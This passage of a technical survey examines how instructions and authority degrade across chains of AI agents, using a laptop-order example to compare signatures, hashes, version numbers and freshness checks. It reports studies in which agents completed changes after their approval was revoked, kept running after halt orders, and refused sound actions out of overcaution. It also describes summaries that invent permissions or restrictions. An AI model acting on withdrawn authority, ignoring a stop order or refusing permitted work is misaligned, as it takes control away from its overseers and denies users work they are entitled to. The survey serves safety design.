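In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured such losses directly. Zeng wrote work briefs about software changes, incidents and deliveries, each containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible, a deadline, a budget or something the reader must not do. Each brief passed along a chain of agents for six hops. Each agent saw only the message it received and had instructions to pass on the complete brief by writing it out again. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message, and a program marked the answers.

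Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly
- JSON, a common data format, with six fixed headings
- lines of the form "subject, predicate, object"
- lines that each pair a label with a value

With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hops in every format. No facts were lost when agents wrote in prose and were told to be exact. Zeng also had each agent first work out which part of the brief was most urgent, which made messages 24% to 53% longer but changed recall by less than two percentage points.

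With a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, between 61.2% and 81.7% of the facts survived, depending on the format. These results can be used to test the compounding formula. The last column shows what would have survived if every hop had lost the same share as the first.

| Model and format | Facts left after hop 1 | Facts left after hop 6 | Formula's prediction for hop 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, label and value | 97.3% | 97.3% | 85% |
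| Small, exact prose | 96.2% | 81.7% | 79% |
| Small, subject–predicate–object | 81.9% | 61.2% | 30% |
| Small, fixed-heading JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% | 26% |
| Small, label and value | 76.5% | 62.3% | 20% |

The formula works well for exact prose, where every hop does the same kind of work. It fails badly for the rigid formats because most of their losses occur at the first hop, when the agent converts prose into the format. Later agents mostly copy. In the laptop chain, the assistant probably turns the manager's casual message into a structured order, so this step deserves the closest check.

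Zeng also tested whether agents repair errors. After the third hop, Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible with a wrong one. The wrong name was still there three hops later in 83% to 100% of chains, about as often as the correct name survived in unaltered chains. No agent could have corrected the error, because nothing else in the message pointed to the right name. Likewise, an agent that receives an order for "40 laptops" can't tell from the order that the manager wants 25.

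The strong model's results may be too optimistic for ordinary delegation, because its agents had to pass on everything. A purchasing agent usually passes on only the part of the job it thinks the next agent needs. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) studied search systems in which one model writes queries for others. Distorted queries and information lost between agents repeatedly caused failures. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy, and could reduce it substantially when the delegating model lacked the relevant knowledge.

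### Losses from repeated editing

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives related evidence about how losses add up, although it tests document editing rather than relayed instructions. It ran 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 professions. A model makes a change, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category, and then has to reverse it, so a perfect model would restore the original document each time. After 20 edits, three of the best models at the time had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was 50%.

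Again, the early losses don't predict the later ones well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after two edits. At a constant rate of loss it would have scored 72% after 20, but it scored 80.9%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, at 91.5% and 91.1%, but after 20 they scored 48.3% and 64.1%. A company that estimates the result of k handovers by testing one and raising its score to the power of k could therefore get a figure that is too high or too low.

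### When each agent summarises the last summary

Agents that shorten what they pass on lose much more. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, compared single agents with chains of eight agents in 56 small text games with hidden rules. The single agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them. In the chain, each agent played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space for the rules of any one game.

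All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. To find the cause, Liu changed one thing at a time:

- When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents cost nothing.
- When the writer of each note could read the complete record but the next agent still got only 300 characters, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest.

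Most of the damage therefore came from basing each note on the previous one. Telling the writers to record evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured list made little difference. In the games, agents work out rules for themselves, and these are harder to pass on than an order they have been given. But the lesson probably still applies, so the purchasing agent should write its request from the manager's order rather than the assistant's summary of it.

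Some parts of an instruction are more likely to disappear than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) extracted 269 requirements that users had stated in 44 real coding-agent sessions before the agent summarised its history. The summaries lost 6.2% of requirements about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A single value of ε hides this difference. At similar rates, a chain of agents would usually keep the instruction to buy laptops but might well lose "and no more than 25".

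Summaries can also add restrictions or permissions, which the compounding formula leaves out. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, summarise unfinished tasks for a successor. Each task had a record of what the agent was allowed to do. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained a restriction that the record did not support, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These are minimum figures, because the AI models that confirmed the cases saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

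Many of the false permissions in the summaries came from an approval that had been withdrawn or a remark by someone who could not approve anything. When Chu restarted the successor from the same point with neutral text in place of the false permission, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The evidence is limited because it covers a single handover and Chu pooled the 120 runs only after seeing the results.

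False restrictions were easier to prevent. Chu replaced a sentence in the system prompt that said some actions need approval with one that explained where such requirements come from. On new kinds of tasks, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Repairing a message from the original

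Agents can repair losses if they can see the original request. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) split maths problems into three or four stages, each handled by a separate model call. They compared a version in which each stage saw only the previous stage's output with one in which it also saw the original problem. Showing the original problem raised accuracy from 15.0% to 55.5% for gemma-3-12B, the model with the largest gap. Adding a similar amount of text with the problem's words blanked out did not help, so the improvement came from the content.

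When only one stage could see the original again, all seven models tested did better if it was the stage just after the lossy handover rather than the stage before. On one of the two sets of problems, showing the original to the earlier stage was slightly worse than doing nothing. So if the purchasing agent tends to drop details, the supplier agent needs to see the manager's original order.

Bu and colleagues also varied what the first stage had to write down. When it listed only the quantities and the question, gemma-3-12B scored 36.5 percentage points lower than when every stage saw the original. When it also had to list the relationships between the quantities, the loss was 7.0 points. The cut in the laptop order is such a relationship. A list that contains "40 laptops" and "25 laptops" has both quantities but doesn't show that one replaces the other.

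In the companion study *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong number in the first stage's output. Showing the original problem to all three later stages raised the share of correct answers by 23 to 39 percentage points on four models. For the model they examined most closely, all the benefit came from the first stage that saw the problem again. Passing along the full message history worked less well because it also contained the error. Two of the models did better when Bu and colleagues replaced the faulty message with an uninformative line, so the wrong number was still misleading them even when they could see the original problem.

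These results show that "never repaired" is too pessimistic for a chain whose agents can consult the source. But maths problems are unusually easy to repair because a model can solve them again from scratch, whereas an agent cannot work out for itself how many laptops the manager wants. According to *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026), an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if a single action is right in every situation that its information leaves open. If the purchasing agent writes "buy the laptops she approved", the message could mean 40 laptops or 25, and no single purchase would be right in both cases. An agent cannot settle the number by reasoning further about the message, but it can by reading the manager's order.

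### Carrying the signed original

The simplest way to give every agent the source is to send the manager's signed order down the whole chain. Each agent adds its own request but leaves her text and signature unchanged. If the purchasing agent mistakenly asks for 30 laptops, the supplier agent can see that the manager wrote 40.

The signature has to be the manager's own. Some systems instead let all their agents share a key for message authentication codes. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a valid code then shows only that some holder of the key produced the message, not that the authority has remained unchanged since the start of the chain.

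After 09:20, the signed original can do harm. Suppose the assistant correctly passes on "25 laptops" in its own words, but the only text with the manager's signature still reads "40". An agent that trusts the original over any later summary will "correct" 25 back to 40. To prevent this, the manager has to sign the change as well. She should sign a complete new order, because the supplier agent can't tell from "make it 25" what to buy or from whom.

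### Hashing the instruction

In Yakung's proposal, every token carries a hash of the original instruction, because the full text may not fit or the manager may not want an outside firm to read it. Each handover copies the hash unchanged. Anyone who has the text can compute its hash and compare the two to confirm that the token derives from that instruction.

The proposal does not require anyone to do this. Its verification procedure checks the signature, the expiry time, the list of earlier tokens and whether anyone has revoked the token, but never compares the hash with a text. The token does not contain the text, so the supplier agent would have to get it some other way. It would need an exact copy, because even adding a full stop changes the hash. If the purchasing agent passes on only a paraphrase, the supplier agent cannot check it against the hash.

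A matching hash proves only that the text is unchanged, not that the agent understands it or that the manager still wants it. At 09:30, the hash of the order for 40 matches. Her order for 25 has a different hash and belongs to a new token, and neither token links the two orders.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) tries to compare meaning instead of exact text. It checks each subtask for suspicious words, then uses a language model to test whether the subtask contradicts the original instruction. If the model detects a contradiction but the subtask contains ordinary workflow terms and no suspicious words, the system treats the subtask as neutral anyway. This avoids blocking harmless steps, but it might also let through a wrong quantity in an ordinary purchase request. Because the comparison is with the original instruction, a subtask to buy 40 laptops still matches after the manager has changed her mind.

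### Binding a token to a purpose

A token can also name the task it is for, such as "laptops for the design team". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that several early proposals bind authority to a task or a single call, but describes this as a shared intuition, not a settled consensus. Binding is proposed because an agent may pass on only part of a task, and the final agent may then use a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the action is authenticated but no longer connected to what the user authorised.

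Purpose binding would stop the supplier agent from using the laptop token to buy monitors. It would not enforce the cut from 40 laptops to 25, because both orders serve the same purpose, unless each order counts as a separate task. The assistant can then close the task for 40, as DelegateGuard cancels a task and everything below it, and open one for 25. The closure has to reach the service before the purchase.

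### Numbering the versions

Unlike these methods, a version number records that one order replaces another. Suppose the manager's first order is "order L-17, version 1: 40 laptops" and her correction is "order L-17, version 2: 25 laptops in total, replacing version 1". The supplier agent rejects version 1 if it arrives after version 2, as with the sequence numbers described earlier.

The difference is that each order has its own count. If one count covered all the manager's messages, a later one about a meeting room could arrive first and cause the agent to reject her correction as too old. Several other details also matter:

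- **Give the new total, not the difference.** An agent that applies "15 fewer" twice will buy 10 laptops. Applying "25 in total" twice changes nothing.
- **Let one service assign the numbers.** If the manager cuts the order to 25 while the finance director cuts it to 30, both may call their change version 2. Each change should name the version it replaces, and the service should accept it only if that version is still the latest and the person is entitled to change the order. The finance director then learns of the manager's change and can decide whether to make another.
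- **Record the version in every sub-order.** Suppose the purchasing agent has split the first order into two orders for 20, placed through two supplier agents. Neither exceeds the new total of 25, so each looks acceptable alone, but together they still come to 40. If both name version 1 as their source, version 2 makes both invalid, and the purchasing agent has to divide the 25 again.

The table compares the four methods. In the second column, the purchasing agent distorts the original order. In the other two, the manager cuts the order to 25 and signs the new one herself.

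| Method | The purchasing agent writes 30 instead of 40 | The order for 25 arrives before the purchase | The order for 25 does not arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed original | The supplier agent can see the mistake | Two valid orders, with nothing to show which one counts | Buys 40 |
| Hash of the original | Shows a mismatch if the agent has the text and checks it | Two valid tokens with different hashes | Buys 40 |
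| Purpose binding | No effect | Both orders serve the same purpose | Buys 40 |
| Version number | No effect | Buys 25, even if the order for 40 arrives later | Buys 40 |

The methods work best together. The manager's complete current order, with her signature, an order number and a version, can be forwarded unchanged to the supplier agent, which then needs neither the earlier conversation nor a summary. That protects against distortion and late messages, but the last column stays the same, because an agent that holds version 1 cannot tell from the message whether version 2 exists. It has to ask the service that assigns the numbers, and asking is most useful at the commit, when the agent can check the latest version as one of the premises.

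If version 2 arrives at 09:31, after the supplier agent has bought 40 laptops, the wording "25 in total" can still keep the agent from buying another 25. But the agent has no instruction to return the extra 15, and the manager may prefer to keep them if the supplier charges for returns.

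## What language models do when authority changes during a task

Someone can tell the supplier agent that the manager has cut her order, or the agent can ask. In the most direct experiment so far, the stronger language models nearly always held back when told in time that their authority had changed. Only one of them requested status checks often enough to protect the owner.

### Five models and 18 tasks

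Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks in which an agent reads some records, prepares a change and then makes it through a service. Two of the models were open (the small Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Gemma 4 31B) and three were commercial (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5). The agent's standing instructions allowed a change only while the approval for it, and the conditions behind that approval, still held.

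Once the agent had prepared the change, a simulated owner removed its authority, for example by withdrawing the approval, editing the record or cancelling the run. There were three versions:

- **Silent:** the agent received no signal.
- **Notice:** a factual statement of what had changed came with the result of the preparation step.
- **Status tool:** the agent received no notice, but could query the current status at any time.

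Each model had 36 runs of each version, with two kinds of change per task. The table counts unauthorised completions, which are runs where the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make. The service did not check authority in these runs.

| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent queried the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
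| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's interface blocked 107 of its 288 runs across the study, under a cybersecurity filter that also catches harmless security work. The filter blocked every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the remaining runs are not a random sample. The blocks probably had little to do with the changes in authority, because they affected a similar share of runs with a change (81 of 216) and without one (26 of 72), and most came before the change.

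For someone designing a delegation system, the most important finding is that notices worked more reliably than the status tool. Notices almost eliminated unauthorised completions for all three commercial models. The status tool did the same only for GPT, which used it in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet used it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorised completions fell only from 30 to 22. So a company should notify the supplier agent of the order for 25 laptops rather than rely on the agent to check a status tool.

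The evidence comes from one researcher, who wrote the rule and simulated the owners, and each task ran only once per condition. The difference between 25 and 30 silent failures therefore means little, but the effect of notices is too large to dismiss. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically until the change. Unauthorised completions fell from 17 to 0 in GPT's 20 pairs, from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34, from 15 to 0 in Fable's 19, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32 and from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22. Lack of ability does not explain the commercial models' failures, because when nobody changed anything, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs and Fable completed all 46 that its provider allowed.

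### Changes the agents could have discovered

The silent results make the agents look more careless than they were. In 22 of the 36 cases, the owner withdrew the approval or closed the route the agent was using, and the agent could not have discovered this with its ordinary tools. If it finished the task, it necessarily did so without authority. Those cases show what happens when nobody passes on a withdrawal, but they don't measure how careful the agent was.

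The other 14 cases are a fairer test because the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, for instance by rereading a record. Gemma completed 13 of these without authority, Qwen 11, Sonnet 9 and GPT 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider allowed. The models still did poorly, each missing or ignoring more than half of the changes it could have found.

In the laptop order, the supplier agent could find out about the price rise, but it could not find out about the manager's message to her assistant unless someone gave it access to the company's order records.

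Some software gives the model no chance to check whether a change is still authorized. LangChain runs an approved change without rechecking anything or consulting the model again. In 23 runs, Santos-Grueiro altered the relevant facts while changes were waiting for approval. LangChain made all 28 pending changes without authority, which no instruction to the model could have prevented.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another LangChain case, a person had approved two edits to version 7 of a support ticket. All five models sent both edits in one message. The first edit moved the ticket to version 8, so the approval no longer covered the second edit, but LangChain made it anyway in all five runs. When Santos-Grueiro added a check at the service, it refused the second edit every time. GPT and Gemma then reread the ticket and made the edit under a new approval.

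How often a model checks whether its authority still holds also seems to depend on the setting. In the coding tasks described below, the release instructions named a status command, but after a silent revocation, neither GPT nor the two Claude models used it before first trying to publish. GPT's good record with the status tool may therefore not carry over to other work.

### What makes a notice work

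A notice can prevent an unauthorised action only if it arrives before the agent acts. Qwen completed the task without authorisation in 15 cases that included a notice. In 12 of them, it had sent the preparation and the change together, so the notice came too late. Requiring the agent to wait for the result of the preparation would have prevented most of the 15 failures.

The wording of what the agent is told also matters. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) used four small open models, blocked about 1,840 changes that had become unsafe, and varied what they told the agent. Retrying was not safe for any of these changes.

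| What the agent learned after the block | Agents that tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the record | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

For the laptops, "the order has changed" is therefore a weak notice, and "The manager replaced the order for 40 with an order for 25 at 09:20" is much better. The same experiments showed why software, not the model, should keep track of versions. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the record had since reached that wrong number, so a version check let an unsafe change through.

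A clear warning can also make agents too cautious. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed the models the result of a validity check and made them commit or abort without checking again. Qwen committed every sound action, but also 207 of the 215 that the check had flagged as invalid. GPT committed only 4 flagged actions but refused all 54 sound ones, saying that it wanted to recheck them first. Gemma and Sonnet committed no flagged actions but refused more than half of the sound ones. Fable committed 8 of 128 flagged actions and 26 of 33 sound ones. One of the two answers was called "safe_commit", which may have influenced the models.

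The best evidence against relying on notices comes from *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026). Agents ran a harmless health check on a server and, after one or two commands, received an order to halt. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept going in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output. When it appeared as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but still finished the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order was in the output.

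These are older models, but Munirathinam found similar results in a second test with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while the others each stopped in at most 5 of 20. A simple program that ended the run when it detected the halt order worked in all 120 runs.

The conflict with Santos-Grueiro's results may come from differences in the agents' instructions. Santos-Grueiro's notices also arrived in tool output, but they stated a fact that the agent's instructions had already made decisive. Munirathinam's halt order came from a server, and nothing in the agent's task explained why the server was entitled to stop it. An agent has some reason to distrust orders in tool output, because an attacker can put text there too. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, the supplier agent's instructions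 should specify in advance whose changes count and what to do when one arrives.

### Full marks for unauthorised actions

Ordinary benchmarks can reward an agent for acting on withdrawn authority. τ-bench, for example, tests agents that serve simulated shop customers. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation) and added a rule that the agent needs current permission to change the customer's account. In one version, the permission was revoked just before the agent's first change.

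Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each completed all three tasks without authority, and Qwen completed one. The official scorer gave all 13 completions full credit because it checks only the final state of the shop's database, and the permission was recorded elsewhere. A company that chose its purchasing agent by such scores would not learn whether the agent respects cancellations.

The agents had no warning of the revocation in that version, so it tests the scorer more than the models. In another version, the revocation happened when the agent first queried the account's status, and the reply included notice of it. Qwen never made the query, but the other four models did, and none of those four then changed the account.

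The coding tasks show what agents do after a refusal. Agents working in OpenHands fixed two old bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested and published the result. They could publish to production, the live version, or to staging, a separate area for trying out a release. Each had its own approval, and agents were instructed to use staging if they lost approval for production.

GPT, Fable and Sonnet did each task twice in every condition, for a combined total of 12 runs per condition:

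| Production approval | Does the service check approval? | Result in 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Yes | 12 published to production |
| Revoked, and the agent could see this | Yes | 12 published to staging |
| Revoked silently | Yes | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Revoked silently | No | 12 published to production without authority |

All the code these models published passed its tests, including the unauthorised releases, so testing would not have caught the problem. The two middle rows are encouraging because the agents didn't keep trying to publish to production, and they gave up in only one run. But the instructions had named the alternative, so this doesn't show that agents can find an authorised alternative by themselves. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps, so their results are weak evidence of how they respond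 to a revocation.

One of the two coding tasks used OpenHands' feature for delegating work to another agent. But Santos-Grueiro did not measure the effect of delegation separately, and there were too few runs to tell whether working in a chain makes agents more or less likely to respect a refusal.

The 18 service tasks are a harder test of recovery. When the service checked authority, 42 of the 108 runs with a change left the agent a permitted way to finish, such as rereading an edited record or completing a missing step. In the other 66, the only correct response was to stop. GPT found the permitted way in 30 of the 42 runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found it in all 29 runs that its provider allowed.

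### Knowing the date without using it

An agent that has the current time may still act as if no time has passed. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user books an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, and the agent notes how to prepare for it. The user returns 30 or 120 days after the appointment and asks how to spend the evening. The notes are unchanged, and nothing records whether the user went.

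The agents could call a clock, and the four models that regularly did so called it in 105 of 112 such conversations. Even so, 42 of the 92 gradable answers treated the appointment as still to come, for instance by telling the user to fast for it. Across several versions of the test, 120 of 346 answers made this mistake, and in 116 of those the model had written in its reasoning that the appointment had passed. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 cases in which new information makes a stored memory wrong, reports the same gap between recognising that something is outdated and acting on it.

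Su and colleagues then gave the agents more help. Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the mistakes from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Stating outright that the appointment date had passed reduced them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. However, about half of the answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although the agents had no evidence that the user had gone. (That count includes hedged remarks, so it overstates the problem.)

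The tests used invented conversations in Chinese, and results varied greatly between models. When given a clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the mistake in 20 of 24 answers and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21, so newer models may not need the extra help. Until that is clear, software should compare the expiry time with the current time and tell the model the result, such as "This order expired at 09:25, five minutes ago." This is safer than giving the model an expiry time and access to a clock.

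Agents also have trouble judging when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) asked people whether an agent should repeat a lookup or use the earlier result, given how much time had passed. The answer depends on the subject, since a share price goes out of date much faster than a regulation. The researchers then tested 18 models on the cases where people clearly agreed. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, no model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message.

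When given timestamps, most models looked things up more often, whether or not they needed to. They also looked things up more in longer conversations, as if the number of messages measured time. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect, but training on examples of people's choices helped a lot. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are probably out of date.

To set an expiry time, an agent must predict how long a task will take, and the evidence that models can do this is no better. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' advance estimates were off by a factor of five to ten in six multi-step tasks. An agent that sets the lifetime of the next agent's token from its own estimate could easily allow 30 minutes for a three-hour job.

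### Old notes and parallel work

Agents that save notes between sessions risk acting on facts that have since changed. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repays a friend through a payment app. It looks up the friend's account from a phone number and saves the result. Later the number passes to someone else, and the agent relies on its note and sends the money to a stranger.

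Ren and Zhang tested this with 700 tasks in simulated apps, repeating each task over six sessions and silently changing the data after the third. Agents that reused their notes succeeded 83.4% of the time when the data had not changed and 18.4% of the time when it had. They also acted on the wrong target in 143 cases (16.8%), while agents without notes did so once. Rechecking the facts behind each note before using it also reduced the wrong actions to one, and cost about a quarter less per success than starting from scratch each time. The supplier agent could recheck a remembered price or delivery address in the same way.

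When several agents work at once, each can make another's information out of date. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, had GPT-5.5 write code that used existing functions in Django, a web framework, while a scripted second worker changed those functions. Each piece of code worked on its own, but the two failed when combined in 105 of 108 runs. The agent could not have discovered the change because it was working on its own copy. When it received a short, accurate message about what the other worker had done, 89 of 108 runs succeeded.

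Xia and colleagues designed those tasks to fail, so the 97% failure rate is not an estimate for everyday work. When they used 417 pairs of real changes from Django's history, they found only one such failure in 834 runs, probably because human reviewers had already made the changes compatible. The messages in their study were also complete and written after the other worker had finished, which agents usually can't count on. Self-organising teams have a related problem. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), agents often edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's work without noticing.

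Users have reported similar failures in ordinary software. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reviewed public bug reports about agent frameworks and confirmed two in which work continued after a cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph agent did not stop when told to. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after the user had cancelled it or its time had run out. The review also lists 24 related reports, including one in which a handover between agents repeated an approved action when the work resumed. In both confirmed cases the framework failed to pass on or carry out the cancellation, so a model better at following instructions would not have helped.

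## How a receiving agent can decide whether to act, ask or refuse

Models often miss or misread changes in authority, so ordinary software should run most of the checks on a delegated instruction before a model acts on it. The checks below are arranged from fixed facts, such as who signed the instruction, to facts that can change at any moment.

1. **Chain.** Verify every signature back to the principal. Check that each handover stays within the limits of the one before it, and that the last one names this agent. If anything fails, refuse.
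2. **Use.** Look up the approval in the ledger of past uses. If it is spent, return the earlier result and do nothing new.
3. **Expiry.** Compare the current time with the earliest expiry time in the chain. Refuse an expired instruction.
4. **Revocation.** Get the current status of every delegation in the chain. If a withdrawal has left the agent without authority, refuse.
5. **Version.** Ask the service that numbers the versions of the order for the latest one. If there is a newer version, refuse the old one and get the new one.
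6. **Premises.** Compare the price and other recorded facts with the values the principal approved. If one has changed, ask.
7. **Confirmation.** If everything has passed, decide whether the remaining risk justifies a question to the principal.
8. **Commit.** Claim the use, and send the action to a service that repeats the checks as it makes the change.

The agent should claim the use last, because it may still refuse before then. The claim has to be a single indivisible step, as in CapLease. Asking the principal takes time, so the agent has to repeat the earlier checks once it has an answer. *Provable Authority* requires this for payments, where the system checks policy and status again after people approve and before it releases the money.

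### Whom to ask

At 09:30 the supplier agent could ask the purchasing agent whether the order for 40 laptops still stands. The purchasing agent would say yes, unaware of the manager's change, which reached only the assistant. Asking several agents is no better if they all got their information from the same place. Zhu and Wang accept neither an agent's own assertion nor a majority vote as proof that work has stopped.

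The question has to reach either the manager, who can change or withdraw the order, or the service that records her changes. The address for the question should be in the part of the order that the manager signed. If the purchasing agent supplied the address, a hijacked purchasing agent could direct the question to itself.

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, gives each person a server that approves and logs tasks for that person's agents. If a service needs a question answered before it grants access, the person's server can answer from its own records, ask the person or pass the question to the agent. For the laptop order, only checking the records or asking the person would help.

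A message changing or cancelling the order needs the same checks as the order itself. A forged change could send the laptops to another address, and a forged cancellation could stop a purchase the manager wants. Someone could also replay a genuine cancellation from last week, unless it names the order and version it cancels. The sender must also have the authority to make the change or cancellation. The purchasing agent can withdraw its own delegation to the supplier agent, but it cannot raise the manager's order to 60.

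The agent can reasonably pause when it gets an unverified cancellation, since a short delay does much less harm than buying 40 unwanted laptops. But it should use the pause to check with the order service and go ahead if the cancellation was false, because otherwise anyone who can send it messages can stop its work.

### When a question is worth its cost

The following model is an illustration, not a tested rule. Suppose the principal changes her mind at an average rate λ, and the instruction has age a, measured from when she gave it or last confirmed it. If changes arrive at random, the probability that the instruction is out of date is

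P = 1 − e^(−λa)

The agent should ask when P × loss > cost of asking.

If the manager changes an order once every eight hours on average and the order is 30 minutes old, λa is 30/480 and P is about 6%. Suppose a question costs $2 of her time. If acting on an outdated order would lose $5,000, the expected loss is about $303, so the agent should ask. If the loss would be $1, the expected loss is 6 cents and the agent should go ahead. Asking and acting break even when the loss would be about $33.

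The supplier agent must count the age from 09:00, when the manager signed. If it counted from 09:10, when it received the order, it would get 4% instead of 6%, and in a long chain the difference could be much larger.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar calculation to long tasks in which an agent may make mistakes. Its model places confirmations where they minimise the total time spent checking, correcting and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, this placement cut completion time by 13.5% compared with asking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study supports weighing the burden of asking against the harm from mistakes, but it measured time rather than unwanted purchases and did not test what happens when a principal changes her mind.

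One weakness of the laptop model is that λ is rarely known. To estimate it, a company would need records of when people changed their minds about similar orders, including changes they never sent. The rate should also exclude changes that the version check would already have found. If that check finds nine out of ten, the probability falls to 0.6% and the expected loss on the $5,000 order to $31. That still justifies a $2 question, but the break-even loss rises to $321. If λ were instead ten times higher, the break-even loss would be about $4. A rough guess at λ is therefore good enough for large purchases but nearly useless when the possible loss falls between those two break-even values.

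Changes to orders also cluster. Suppose the manager revises her orders an average of once during a one-hour budget review, and never in the other seven hours of the working day. The average is still one change in eight hours, which gives a 6% probability that a 30-minute-old order is out of date. But the actual probability is 39% at the end of the review and zero before it starts. An agent would do better to raise its estimate when it knows that a review is under way or that the manager has just changed another order.

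The formula's most serious weakness is that it treats delays as accidents. Santos-Grueiro assumes an attacker who can delay or reorder steps after an agent has seen a valid approval. Such an attacker can deliver every routine message and hold back only the one that cuts the order to 25. Nearly all the orders the attacker interferes with are out of date, whatever λ is. If someone could profit from the old order, such as a supplier who would rather sell 40 laptops than 25, it is safer to set P to 1 and ask whenever the possible loss exceeds the cost of asking.

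### When the agent cannot get an answer

An attacker who can hold back a correction can probably also block the agent's question, and an ordinary network fault has the same effect. Designers disagree about what the agent should do when its question doesn't get through.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a gateway that checks agents' authority. At its higher security levels, if the gateway cannot reach the revocation service, it assumes its information is out of date and rejects the request. Otherwise an attacker could cut the gateway off from the service and then use a revoked certificate.

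The strict rule instead lets an attacker stop agents by keeping the network down. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which also blocks all actions after a long enough disconnection, acknowledges that such an attack can halt every agent in the affected area. It recommends backup routes to the service that vouches for the agents. It accepts this risk for medical monitoring and power grids, which seems doubtful because stopping a patient monitor can itself do harm.

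*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) lets an agent that loses contact keep using its old authority for a set number of operations. Any revocations it missed take effect when the connection returns. This limits the number of unauthorised actions, but not their severity. The paper acknowledges that a hijacked agent could use its permitted operations for the most damaging actions available.

A compromise is to decide by type of action. Under *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, a disconnected service may still display old information if it is labeled as old. The service must reject or hold high-risk calls when it cannot confirm critical evidence. Once reconnected, it checks the evidence again instead of assuming its stored copy is current.

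This seems right for most purchases, because laptops that arrive a day late do little harm. For a cooling system or a patient monitor, where stopping may be worse than following an old instruction, the principal should specify in advance what the agent may continue to do and for how long, so that the agent doesn't have to work this out during an outage. There should also be a limit on how long an order is held, and the token's expiry time can set it.

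### Age limits that depend on the risk

Many systems use one maximum age for everything, such as Ratify's five minutes for a signed challenge. A fixed limit is easy to implement and audit. But the confirmation model gives very different limits for different losses. Solving it for the age at which a question becomes worthwhile gives

maximum age = −(1/λ) × ln(1 − cost of asking / loss)

With one change per eight hours and a $2 question, the results are:

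| Loss if the order is out of date | Maximum age without a question |
|---|---|
| $1 | No limit |
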